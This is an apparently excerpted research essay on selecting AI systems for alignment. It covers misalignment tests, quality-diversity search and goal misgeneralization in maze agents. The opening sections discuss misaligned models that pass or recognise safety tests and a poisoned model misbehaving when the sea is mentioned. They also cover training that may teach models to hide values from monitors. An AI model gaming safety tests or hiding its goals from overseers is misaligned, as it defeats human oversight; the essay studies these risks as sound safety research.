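Developers might also select for safety by training several AI systems, testing each for signs that it pursues something they did not intend, and discarding those that fail. This favours aligned systems, which pursue what the developers intended, but also misaligned ones that happen to pass.

MacDermott (2025) argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* that discarding AIs that fail a misalignment test is much safer than training AIs to pass it. In MacDermott's example, 10% of training ideas produce an aligned AI, 90% of aligned AIs pass the test and 90% of misaligned ones fail. Out of 100 AIs, nine of the ten aligned ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 misaligned ones. An AI that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test.

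Now suppose the training objective also penalizes failing the test. MacDermott assumes that any misaligned AI that fails could pass after a small change to its weights. Training would probably make that change and leave the AI misaligned. Nearly all the AIs would then pass, and about 10% would be aligned, as before.

Whether aligned AIs outnumber misaligned ones among those that pass depends on how common they were to begin with and how well the test separates them:

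$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

The table applies this formula to several cases in which 90% of aligned AIs pass.

| Aligned before testing | Misaligned AIs that pass | Aligned among those that pass | Average tries to get a pass |
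|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 45% | 18% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10% | 8% | 9.3 |
| 1% | 45% | 2% | 2.2 |

MacDermott concedes that discarding failures achieves little if alignment is rare and the test is weak, as in the last row. Using several tests could help if their errors are independent. Two independent tests as good as the one in MacDermott's example would raise the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 90%. If both tests miss the same misaligned AIs, the second adds much less.

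Some misaligned systems may pass a test because it never creates the situation where they misbehave. In an experiment that Qureshi describes in an interview summary, researchers trained a model on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. The model generally behaved well, but became misaligned when a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. A test without such prompts would not select against this fault.

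The chance of selecting an AI that games the test also depends on whether developers take the first AI that passes or the one with the highest score. Suppose one AI in 100 learns to recognise the test and gets a perfect score, which no honest AI does. In MacDermott's example, the first AI to pass would be a test-recogniser only about 5% of the time. The highest scorer out of 100 would be a test-recogniser 63% of the time, by the same formula as for exploits. MacDermott's argument assumes that developers sample AIs until one passes. He acknowledges that real validation usually goes further, because developers aim for the highest score and use earlier results to choose what to try next, but he thinks overfitting is still much less of a problem in validation than in training. Results from Eimer and colleagues suggest that it can be serious in reinforcement learning, although their search programs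 overfitted to lucky seeds, not to a safety test.

### When might training on the test be better?

A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training on a test changes both parts of the formula. It may make the test less informative, but it may also produce more aligned AIs. If training on the test raised the share of aligned AIs from 10% to 60%, the result would be better than MacDermott's 50%, even if every AI then passed the test, making it useless.

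The reply argues that this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake its answers and its values may still be easy to shape. Later, the same pressure might only teach the model to hide them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether training can fix the underlying fault as easily as hide it, and MacDermott's example assumes that it can't.

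Another objection is that training runs are not independent. If several AIs fail, the whole approach may be bad, so the next pass deserves less trust. Suppose an approach is equally likely to produce aligned AIs 20% of the time or never. If the first AI trained passes MacDermott's test, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first ten fail and the eleventh passes, the eleventh has only about a 19% chance of being aligned.

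This objection is especially strong for runs that differ only in their seed. Each of MacDermott's AIs comes from a randomly chosen training idea, while these runs all use the same recipe. If that recipe nearly always produces the same fault, training more seeds mainly gives faulty AIs more chances to pass.

Cost also limits how many runs developers can discard. In the reply's hypothetical example, each run costs $10 billion, and a company might throw away only a few before it gives up on discarding runs. The reply recommends using a good test on disposable runs to learn which training methods to abandon, then working on a method that produces aligned AIs more often.

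## Can the alternative strategies be found on purpose?

Methods that search for alternatives directly can find strategies that hundreds of reruns would miss. But each method finds only the kinds of difference that its designers looked for or that it can reach, and none can show that it has found every strategy.

### What reruns miss

Running training with a new seed samples a strategy at random, and the strategies that training reaches most easily appear most often. If a strategy appears in 1% of runs, a researcher needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it, however well it performs.

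In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) study a case where the best strategy is hard to reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose a stag or a hare. If both choose the stag, each gets 4, and if both choose the hare, each gets 1. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 3 and the stag hunter loses 10.

Suppose agent B hunts the stag with probability q. Agent A's average reward is then 4q − 10(1 − q) for hunting the stag and 3q + (1 − q) for hunting the hare, so the stag is better only if q is above 11/12, or about 92%. If both agents start with random probabilities between 0 and 1, both start below this threshold in about 84% of runs, and policy gradients then lead both to hunt hares. At most 16% of runs can therefore reach the better outcome, where both hunt the stag. If a lone stag hunter loses 100 instead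 of 10, the limit falls to 2%, and a 95% chance of finding the better outcome requires at least 150 runs.

Tang and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. They also trained PPO agents ten times at each of four penalties. The agents rarely learned to hunt the stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

Reruns can still produce variety. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes an earlier experiment that evolved simulated soft robots. Most robots within a run were similar, but different runs produced robots that moved in different ways. However, the robots rarely included a stiff, bone-like material, even after the researchers tried many settings and tasks to encourage it.

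### How MAP-Elites works

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, looks for the best solution of every kind. It belongs to a family of methods known as quality-diversity, which search for many good solutions that differ in behaviour. The user first chooses descriptors, which are measurable features such as a robot's height and weight, and divides their range into a grid of cells. The algorithm then works as follows:

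1. Generate some random solutions, test them, and put each one in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, keep the better one.
2. Pick a filled cell at random and make a copy of its solution with a small random change, or mutation.
3. Test the copy to measure its performance and its descriptors.
4. If the copy's cell is empty or holds a worse solution, store the copy there. Otherwise, discard it.
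5. Return to step 2.

The seven-cell corridor is a small example. The left end gives a reward of 1 and the right end gives 2, and this time the cell just right of the start also holds a coin worth 0.1. A solution is a fixed plan of three steps, such as LLR for left, left, right. The descriptor is the number of steps to the right, from 0 to 3, so the grid has four cells. A mutation changes one step.

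| Plan | Source | Steps right | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | Random | 0 | 1 | Stored |
| LLR | Mutation of LLL | 1 | 0 | Stored in an empty cell |
| RLL | Mutation of LLL | 1 | 0.1 | Replaces LLR |
| RRL | Mutation of RLL | 2 | 0.1 | Stored in an empty cell |
| LRL | Mutation of RRL | 1 | 0 | Discarded, because RLL is better |
| RRR | Mutation of RRL | 3 | 2.1 | Stored in an empty cell |

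An algorithm that kept only the highest-scoring plan would have stayed at LLL, because any single change to it lowers the score. MAP-Elites reached RRR through two low-scoring plans, which it kept because each was the best of its kind. It also kept LLL, so the final grid holds a plan for each end of the corridor.

For the soft robots, Mouret and Clune used two descriptors, body size and the share of bone in the body. A single run produced robots across a wide range of both, from fast two-legged ones that resembled rabbits to slow ones with a heavy shell like a turtle's. The best robot was not significantly faster than the best from ordinary evolution. MAP-Elites did find better top solutions across 20 runs when evolving neural networks to recognize patterns, a problem that is harder for ordinary evolution. Mouret and Clune describe all these results as preliminary.

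Go-Explore and TopoExplore also keep an archive, but they store places an agent has reached, while MAP-Elites stores complete solutions.

### A robot that recovers from damage

A collection of alternatives is useful when the usual strategy stops working. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for unforeseen injuries. Each gait, or way of walking, had 36 settings that controlled how the legs moved. The six descriptors were the share of time each leg touched the ground, and performance was the distance covered in five seconds.

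MAP-Elites tested 40 million gaits in a simulation of the undamaged robot over about two weeks on one computer, and kept about 13,000. When the real robot was damaged, it tried the gait with the highest predicted speed. A statistical model then used the result to adjust the predictions for that gait and similar ones, and the robot chose its next test. The robot stopped testing once a gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

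The researchers damaged the robot in four ways, including removing one or two legs. With a standard hand-designed gait, the damaged robot walked at only 0.03 to 0.05 metres per second. With the new method, its median speed was 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, depending on the damage. The robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to adapt. Even without damage, the method found gaits about 30% faster than the hand-designed one.

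The search needed the grid to be this fast. When the researchers applied the same kind of statistical search directly to the 36 settings, it did not find a working gait. Researchers continue to study the problem, for example in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025), which cites the experiment.

### Combining the search with policy gradients

MAP-Elites needs a very large number of tests, as Vassiliades and Mouret acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (2018). Random changes are also an inefficient way to improve a neural network with millions of weights. A policy gradient helps because it gives a direction that improves the policy on average.

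One way to combine the two is to keep the grid but replace some mutations with policy-gradient training. The algorithm copies a policy from a random cell, trains the copy, and stores it in the cell that matches its new behaviour. Some random mutations would still help spread solutions across the grid, because the gradient updates are designed to increase return, not to fill empty cells.

Tang and colleagues took inspiration from MAP-Elites in a different way. Their method, reward-randomized policy gradient, has no grid. It trains policies on many altered versions of the reward, because a strategy that is hard to reach under the original reward may be easy to reach under another:

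1. Draw several random versions of the reward.
2. Train a separate set of agents on each version with policy gradients.
3. Test all the resulting strategies under the original reward and choose the best.
4. Continue training that one under the original reward.

In the stag hunt, this means drawing new payoffs at random. Many of these payoffs make hunting the stag attractive or remove most of the risk. Tang and colleagues prove that the probability of finding the stag strategy with N draws is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Six draws therefore give a 95% chance, however large the original penalty. When the penalty is 100, getting the same chance by rerunning takes at least 150 reruns.

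Training agents under an altered reward and then under the original one also worked in Monster-Hunt, a game on a five-by-five grid. Each agent earns 5 points when the two catch a monster together and 2 for eating an apple, but loses 2 if it meets the monster alone. When the altered reward counted only joint catches, agents learned to meet in a corner and wait for the monster. After further training under the original reward, they learned to meet first and then chase it together, which earned them even more. Agents trained with six other methods, including several designed to improve exploration, earned less.

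The gap was larger in a two-player version of Agar.io, a game in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. When there was no penalty for being eaten, reward randomization averaged 8.9 points, compared with 3.3 for population-based training, which here trained the same number of policies in parallel on the original reward. In one of the new strategies, the agents took turns splitting off part of themselves for the other to eat, so that both kept collecting rewards. The altered reward that produced this strategy did so only occasionally, so chance still mattered. Each experiment used three seeds.

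The collection of strategies was also useful for training. Tang and colleagues trained a Monster-Hunt agent against a mix of the strategies they had found, without telling it which one it faced. The agent averaged about 21 joint catches and three apples per episode with a new partner that tended to cooperate, and about three joint catches and 14 apples with one that only ate apples.

### Branching at a saddle

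Reward randomization needs a reward with several parts to vary. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) instead uses the shape of the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, to look for other strategies. In reinforcement learning, the loss can be the negative of the average return.

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is a set of weights. The gradient gives the slope, and the Hessian is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope changes. A small move along one of the Hessian's eigenvectors changes the slope only in that direction, and the matching eigenvalue measures the curvature in that direction. A negative eigenvalue means that the ground curves downwards. A saddle is a flat point where the ground curves down in some directions and up in others, like a mountain pass.

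A loss with two weights, x and y, shows how this works:

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{x^4}{4} + \frac{y^2}{2}, \qquad \nabla L = \begin{pmatrix} -x + x^3 \\ y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H = \begin{pmatrix} -1 + 3x^2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The slope is zero at three points, where y is 0 and x is −1, 0 or 1. At the origin, the eigenvector along the x-axis has eigenvalue −1 and the one along the y-axis has eigenvalue 1, so the origin is a saddle. At x = 1 and x = −1, the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, so both points are minima, each with a loss of −1/4.

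Ordinary gradient descent ends at x = 1 if it starts slightly to the right of the origin and at x = −1 if it starts slightly to the left. Ridge Rider starts at the origin and sends one copy in each direction along the x-axis. With steps of 0.1, each copy's loss falls from 0 to about −0.005 after one step and −0.109 after five. Once a copy is more than about 0.58 from the origin, the curvature becomes positive, and gradient descent can take it to the nearest minimum.

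The matching game from the discussion of equally good strategies has a similar saddle where both agents choose each option half the time. Neither agent can improve by changing alone, but the loss falls if both move towards the same option and rises if they move towards different ones. Moving along the eigenvector with the negative eigenvalue therefore leads to one convention or the other, depending on the direction.

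If there are only two minima, a few reruns would probably find both. Reruns work less well when a saddle has several downhill directions, because gradient descent curves towards the steepest one. For example, if two directions have eigenvalues of −1 and −0.5 and the step size is 0.1, a small displacement grows by 10% per step along the first and 5% along the second. After 50 steps, it has grown about 117-fold along the first and 11-fold along the second. Runs that start near such a saddle therefore tend to end up in the same places, even if they start in different directions.

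Ridge Rider forces its copies to take the other directions as well:

1. Find a saddle to start from. For a small policy, this can be the point where it chooses all actions with equal probability.
2. Calculate the Hessian's eigenvectors and make copies that move along those with negative eigenvalues, in both directions.
3. After each step, recalculate the eigenvectors and follow the one closest to the previous direction.
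4. When the curvature is no longer negative or the loss stops falling, branch again or finish with gradient descent.

### Results and costs of Ridge Rider

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested this on decision trees in which an agent turns left or right until it reaches an end point worth −1 or 10. They generated 20 random trees at each of four depths and measured the percentage of the good end points each method found with the same number of steps. Ridge Rider often found over 90%, while gradient descent from random starting points never averaged more than 50%.

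Ridge Rider can also help separate runs reach the same solution. In a harder version of the lever-matching game, seven levers pay 1, two pay 0.8 and one pays 0.6. If players from separate runs choose among the seven levers that pay 1, they match one time in seven and average 0.14. If they choose between the two that pay 0.8, they match half the time and average 0.4. The best choice is the lever that pays 0.6, because there is only one and players who choose it always match.

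The identical levers have equal eigenvalues, so their order in Ridge Rider's list is arbitrary and can differ between runs. The unique lever has its own eigenvalue, so its position stays the same. The players agree beforehand to run the search several times and use the branch that matches best between runs, which leads both to choose the 0.6 lever. Unlike Other-Play, the method does not require anyone to specify which levers are interchangeable.

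The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, far too many to calculate after every step. *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning* (2024) still describes the full calculation as often too demanding to be practical. An approximate version of Ridge Rider calculates only the Hessian's effect on a chosen direction, which takes much less computation.

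The approximate version trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits with about 98% accuracy. Accuracy never exceeded 30% when the method followed random downhill directions, or 90% when it kept the first eigenvector without updating it. The first direction also affected which digits the network learned early on, with some branches learning 0 and 1 first and others learning 8.

Digit recognition is still a much easier problem than most in deep reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning tests used small trees and mostly exact gradients. Ridge Rider also did better than an ordinary method when it estimated the gradients from sampled episodes. Parker-Holder and colleagues say that harder problems will require better ways to handle noise and to find and follow eigenvectors.

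### When agents pull in different directions

In a game, each agent has its own loss, and a step that lowers one agent's loss can raise another's. Training can then cycle, as it does in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't. The game's version of the Hessian can have complex eigenvalues, which describe this rotation, so there may be no straight ridge to follow.

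Lorraine, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov Exponents for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, therefore look for any place where a small change in the starting weights leads to very different training. Their measure is an average over k steps of how quickly two nearby runs separate:

$$\hat{\lambda}_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j \log \lVert J_j d \rVert^2$$

Here, d is a small difference between the runs, scaled to length 1, and Jⱼ describes how step j of training changes it. In the example with two minima and a step size of 0.1, a difference along the x-axis grows by 10% per step near the saddle, which contributes 0.19 to the average. Near a minimum it shrinks by 20% per step, which contributes −0.45. The method adjusts the starting weights to make this measure large, then sends copies in opposite directions along the line of fastest separation.

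Lorraine and colleagues tested the new method on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The method found strategies of cooperation, defection and reciprocity. It also found both solutions in a small game that combined this dilemma with matching pennies. Ridge Rider's usual starting point could not lead to both, because there was no saddle near the branching point.

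Rerunning training with more seeds won't produce a strategy that the learning algorithm can't reach. In the same small game, ordinary gradient training reached only one of the solutions from every starting point tested, while another learning algorithm reached them all.

### A diverse team of AlphaZero players

Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, applied quality-diversity to chess by training a team of ten AlphaZero players. The players share one network, with an extra input that identifies the player. One of them, player 0, learns only to win. The other nine also earn a reward for having their pieces on different squares, on average, from those of the most similar teammate. This reward is proportional to

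$$1 - (d/\ell)^3$$

where d is the distance between the two players' average piece positions and ℓ is a target distance. The reward falls to zero at the target and becomes negative beyond it, which discourages players from becoming different at the expense of playing well.

The players learned different habits. One castled later than the others, and another preferred to develop a bishop to the side of the board. Across 3,233 opening positions, the team chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position with 400 search simulations, but only 1.65 with 100,000. The number may fall because more search shows that some of the moves are worse, or because the team's diversity depends on the 400 simulations it used in training.

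Zahavy and colleagues tested the team on puzzles that confuse chess engines. Ordinary AlphaZero, with a smaller training setup, solved about 4% of one set of 53 positions. It solved 96% when it could start practice games from those positions. It had therefore failed because normal self-play rarely produced similar positions. Players that steer games towards different positions should be less likely to share such gaps.

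The team's advantage over player 0 depended on the set of puzzles. In the full-size experiment, a rule chose one player's answer using search statistics and not the solution. On 200 puzzles that were hard for engines, the chosen answers were right about nine percentage points more often than player 0's. On the other four sets, the gain was less than two points or there was none. Often a player on the team found the right answer, but the rule did not choose it.

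In matches, player 0 was about 30 Elo points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero. The team was about 50 points stronger than ordinary AlphaZero when the best player for each opening played, but the researchers chose that player using its results in 499 other games from the same opening. The 50-point gain therefore depends on playing many practice games from an opening before choosing who plays it.

Changing only the random seed also produced useful variety. Three separate AlphaZero runs, treated as a team, solved more puzzles than one run. Three runs of the diverse version solved considerably more, although they had 15 players rather than three. Training one diverse team takes about as much computation as training a single AlphaZero, or a third as much as training three.

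### How complete is the list?

The decision trees were unusual because Parker-Holder and colleagues could count every good end point. In most tasks, nobody knows how many strategies exist.

Rerunning training with different seeds gives a rough estimate of how likely the next run is to find a new strategy. If exactly four strategies appear only once in 100 runs, that chance is about 4%. The list of strategies can still be incomplete when the estimate is near zero, because a strategy that appears in one run in 1,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in any of the 100 runs.

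The six-legged robot's grid had five levels for each of six descriptors, or 15,625 cells, and about 13,000 held a gait. The grid doesn't show whether the other cells were physically impossible to fill or the search failed to find gaits for them. Each cell also keeps only one solution, so the algorithm discards other strategies that have the same descriptors.

MAP-Elites also depends on chance. Mouret and Clune found that separate runs produced similar overall patterns of performance but different robot designs. Vassiliades and Mouret later argued that the best solutions probably cluster in a small part of the space of possible designs, even when they behave very differently. MAP-Elites can therefore fill its grid and still leave much of that space unexplored.

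### Who decides what counts as different?

In the corridor example, the plans LRR, RLR and RRL all share a cell because each has two steps to the right. If the descriptor were the first step instead, LRR would share a cell with LLL, and the better plan would replace the other. Which descriptor is more useful depends on what the researcher wants to know.

Other methods involve similar choices. Tang and colleagues chose which parts of the reward to vary, and Zahavy and colleagues counted chess players as different if their pieces stood on different squares. Ridge Rider doesn't need descriptors, but separate ridges can lead to the same behaviour, so someone still has to judge which of its solutions differ in ways that matter.

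The choice of descriptor is not always critical. The damaged robot recovered about as well when Cully and colleagues used other descriptors, even six picked at random from a list of 63. But people had written that list too, and the robot only needed a varied set of gaits, not any particular kind. A researcher looking for a particular difference needs a descriptor that can detect it. In the maze experiments, for example, a grid based on behaviour in the training mazes could put an agent that prefers lines in the same cell as one that prefers gems, and keep only the faster of the two.

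## Does the seed change the goal an agent learns?

The seed can change an agent's goal, at least in small mazes. In the first section, maze agents that differed only in their seed competently pursued different objects when offered a green line and a yellow gem. But such agents behave differently in some tests and mostly alike in others, and some of the apparent differences in goals come from how the agents see colour.

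### Telling goals from competence

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define goals by behaviour. An agent's behaviour fits a goal in a given setting if the agent performs the matching task well. This doesn't require the network to represent the goal or the agent to desire anything. Several goals can fit the same behaviour. For example, an agent that reliably reaches a yellow line could be pursuing lines or anything yellow. Goal misgeneralization occurs when these goals call for different behaviour in a new situation and the agent competently pursues one that the designer did not intend.

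In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot skilfully past obstacles and kept losing reward. When they instead flipped the agent's view vertically, the agent got stuck. We can't infer anything about its goal from this second failure, because the agent could no longer navigate.

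A test of an agent's goal therefore has to measure its competence separately. An agent that wanders at random in a maze with two objects will reach each one first about half the time, and so will a skilled agent with no preference. Competence can also make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans ahead using a biased estimate of what is rewarding. If the agent gets better at predicting what will happen, it will pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

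*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this distinction by comparing how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path: that the agent was trying to reach some goal, or that it was following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

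### Coins, cheese and gems

Langosco and colleagues' main experiments used simple video games. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, an agent that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

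In another version of the maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds, which suggests that the seed made little difference.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found a weakness in the gem result. The agent sees a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made the line disappear about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent may often have gone to the gem because that was the only object it could see.

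### One hundred agents and a yellow line

Ramanauskas and Şimşek simplified the maze for their own experiments. It was always five squares by five and had no dead ends, so an agent could reach either object without crossing the other. They also redrew the objects in pure colours that stayed visible in the agent's view. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a GPU instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents with different seeds. They trained each agent for 10 million steps and then tested it on the same 1,000 mazes.

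A competent agent took about four steps on average to reach either object, and a random agent took about 96. Even an agent with a perfect preference would sometimes step on the other object on its way to the preferred one. In a test with an invisible second object, this happened about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. Several were equally competent but had no preference. When the researchers tested the same 100 agents with a green line instead, the competent agents split between the line and the gem. When the line was blue, the agents went for the gem, and some became less competent.

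The green-line test is the clearest evidence that a seed can change what an agent pursues, and the designer could not have predicted this from the agents' training scores.

### What the colour channels explain

A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, called channels, which give the amount of red, green and blue at each point. Yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by using the red channel, the green channel or both. On a black background, the objects appear in the channels as follows:

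| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line | Nothing |
| Red line | Line | Nothing | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line | Nothing |
| Blue line | Nothing | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem | Nothing |

An agent that uses only the green channel should prefer a green line to the gem, because in that channel the line looks just like the training goal, while the gem has the right brightness but the wrong shape. An agent that uses only the red channel can't see the green line, so it should go to the gem. An agent that uses both channels might prefer the gem to either line, because the gem appears in both channels.

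On this account, an agent can seem to prefer shape in one test and colour in another even though what it has learned hasn't changed. The agent that uses the green channel would choose the green line over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape, and the gem over a red line, which looks like a preference for colour.

The first 100 agents mostly agreed when the line was red but not when it was green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the patterned backgrounds, whose colours were spread unevenly across the channels, caused this difference. They trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines were much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference.

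The researchers also found that agents that preferred the green line to the red line often preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), less than the researchers had expected. Both tests include the red line, so some of the agreement could come from anything that made red lines hard to see or unattractive, such as the colours of the maze walls.

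Some results don't fit this account. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. It may have learned to recognize the shape as well as a colour. A larger problem came from another 100 agents that learned to reach a red line on a black background. A red line appears in only one channel, so the agents could only use that channel to detect it. A yellow line looks the same as a red line in that channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents to choose it over a red gem. Instead, the agents split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain. Some agents may also have learned to avoid green as well as to seek red, since in other tests these agents seemed to steer away from green and blue lines.

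### One agent in 512

Rare goals are harder to study. Ramanauskas and Şimşek next trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, so agents can find it in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, in 1,000 mazes per pair.

Agent-439 was the only highly competent agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Reliance on the blue channel could partly explain this, because yellow contains no blue, but it doesn't seem to be enough, since Agent-410 had a very strong preference for blue lines and did not share this behaviour. Two other agents seemed to ignore the blue channel, and Agent-2875 did worse than a random agent when both lines were pure red, green or blue.

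Testing on 1,000 mazes measures a preference to within about three percentage points, so Agent-439's preference is not a fluke of testing. However, the researchers took 22 measurements on each agent before looking for unusual ones, so they were likely to find some that stood out on at least one measurement. A single case is also poor evidence of how common a preference is, because finding one in 512 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

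If the rate is 1 in 500, a researcher would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent, by the earlier formula for missed outcomes. One hundred runs would have an 18% chance of including one, and 512 runs a 64% chance. The 1,500 runs would take about 1,000 GPU-hours in the simplified maze and about 60,000 in the original, which is nearly seven years on a single GPU. Even then, the researcher would notice the unusual agent only by testing the right pair of objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether the most advanced AI models could have similar outliers, and note that repeating their experiment on such models would be infeasible.

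### Underspecification

Training is underspecified when many solutions do equally well in it. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes this as a gap between what people want from a model and what its training enforces.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes according to

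$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, N is the population, β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. At the start, S is nearly equal to N, so infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Suppose early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate of 0.3 with ten infectious days fits this, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. But in the first case, 30% of the population is infected at the peak, compared with less than 5% in the second. The early data can't tell us which is right, and the answer that a fitting program returns depends on where it starts.

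D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated copies, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's score on the ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the altered ones. In another experiment, models that compared the meanings of sentences had similar accuracy, but their reliance on gender stereotypes about occupations varied widely with the seed.

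These experiments show that seeds can change behaviour in new situations, but not necessarily that they change goals. A classifier that does badly on pixelated images is less competent, but we wouldn't say it is pursuing a different goal.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a structural problem, where the training data favour the wrong solution. For example, a skin cancer classifier may learn to rely on the ink marks that doctors make around suspicious lesions, because the marks help predict the diagnosis in its training data. Models with a structural problem should share a fault, while those from underspecified training can have different ones. The agents' split over the green line suggests underspecification. The blind spot that Go engines share looks more like a structural problem, although nobody has tested it across many seeds.

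Underspecification does not guarantee that runs will differ. Shah and colleagues note that the solution training finds depends both on random effects, such as the initial weights, and on inductive biases, which make a network learn some solutions more readily than others. If a bias is strong enough, the agents in every run will learn the same goal even though the reward would allow another. This could be why the CoinRun agents consistently ran to the right.

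### How predictable are learned goals?

If inductive biases have a strong effect, an agent's preferences should be predictable from its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 298 agents. Each learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, and many then trained to reach a different object in a second stage. The researchers tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

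They first asked whether each agent's choices were coherent. For each agent, they gave every object a score V, as in chess ratings, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(V_A-V_B)/400}}$$

They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted in 89.7% of cases which object an agent would choose more often. An agent that preferred A to B and B to C therefore usually preferred A to C, even though its training never required it to choose between such objects.

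This result concerns consistency within each agent, and two perfectly coherent agents could still have opposite preferences. Better evidence of regularity between agents comes from a second model, which predicts an agent's preferences from the goals it trained on and their order. Brown and Young compared this model's errors with those of random guessing and of a method that calculates separate scores for each agent from that agent's own choices. The model achieved nearly four fifths of that method's improvement over guessing, and it did almost as well on types of training absent from its data.

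Early goals often persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, in addition to crosses. An earlier goal could also stop an agent from learning a new one. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued the cross shape much less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. It could already reach the new goal by looking for red, so learning the shape would have helped it little.

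The order of training therefore mattered when two goals shared a colour or a shape. But a version of the model that ignored the order predicted preferences almost as well, so the overall effect was small. A version that used only the latest goal did much worse.

Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they could not measure how much preferences vary between seeds. They suggest that the large number of related training setups serves a similar purpose to extra seeds. This is reasonable for average trends, such as the tendency of shape to matter more than colour. But without a second run of each setup, they could not tell whether one agent's unusual preference came from its seed. The agents were also not fully independent. They made many of the two-stage agents by copying first-stage agents and training the copies further, so a quirk in one first-stage run could have affected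 all its copies.

The model's success limits how large the effect of the seed could have been. The model had no information about seeds, so any effect they had must be part of what it failed to predict, along with the model's own errors. This doesn't contradict the maze results from Ramanauskas and Şimşek. Their agents could detect yellow in either of two channels, while Brown and Young's coloured training goals were red or blue, which each use only one. Brown and Young's agents may therefore have had fewer equally good ways to recognize the goal.

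### Making the intended goal matter

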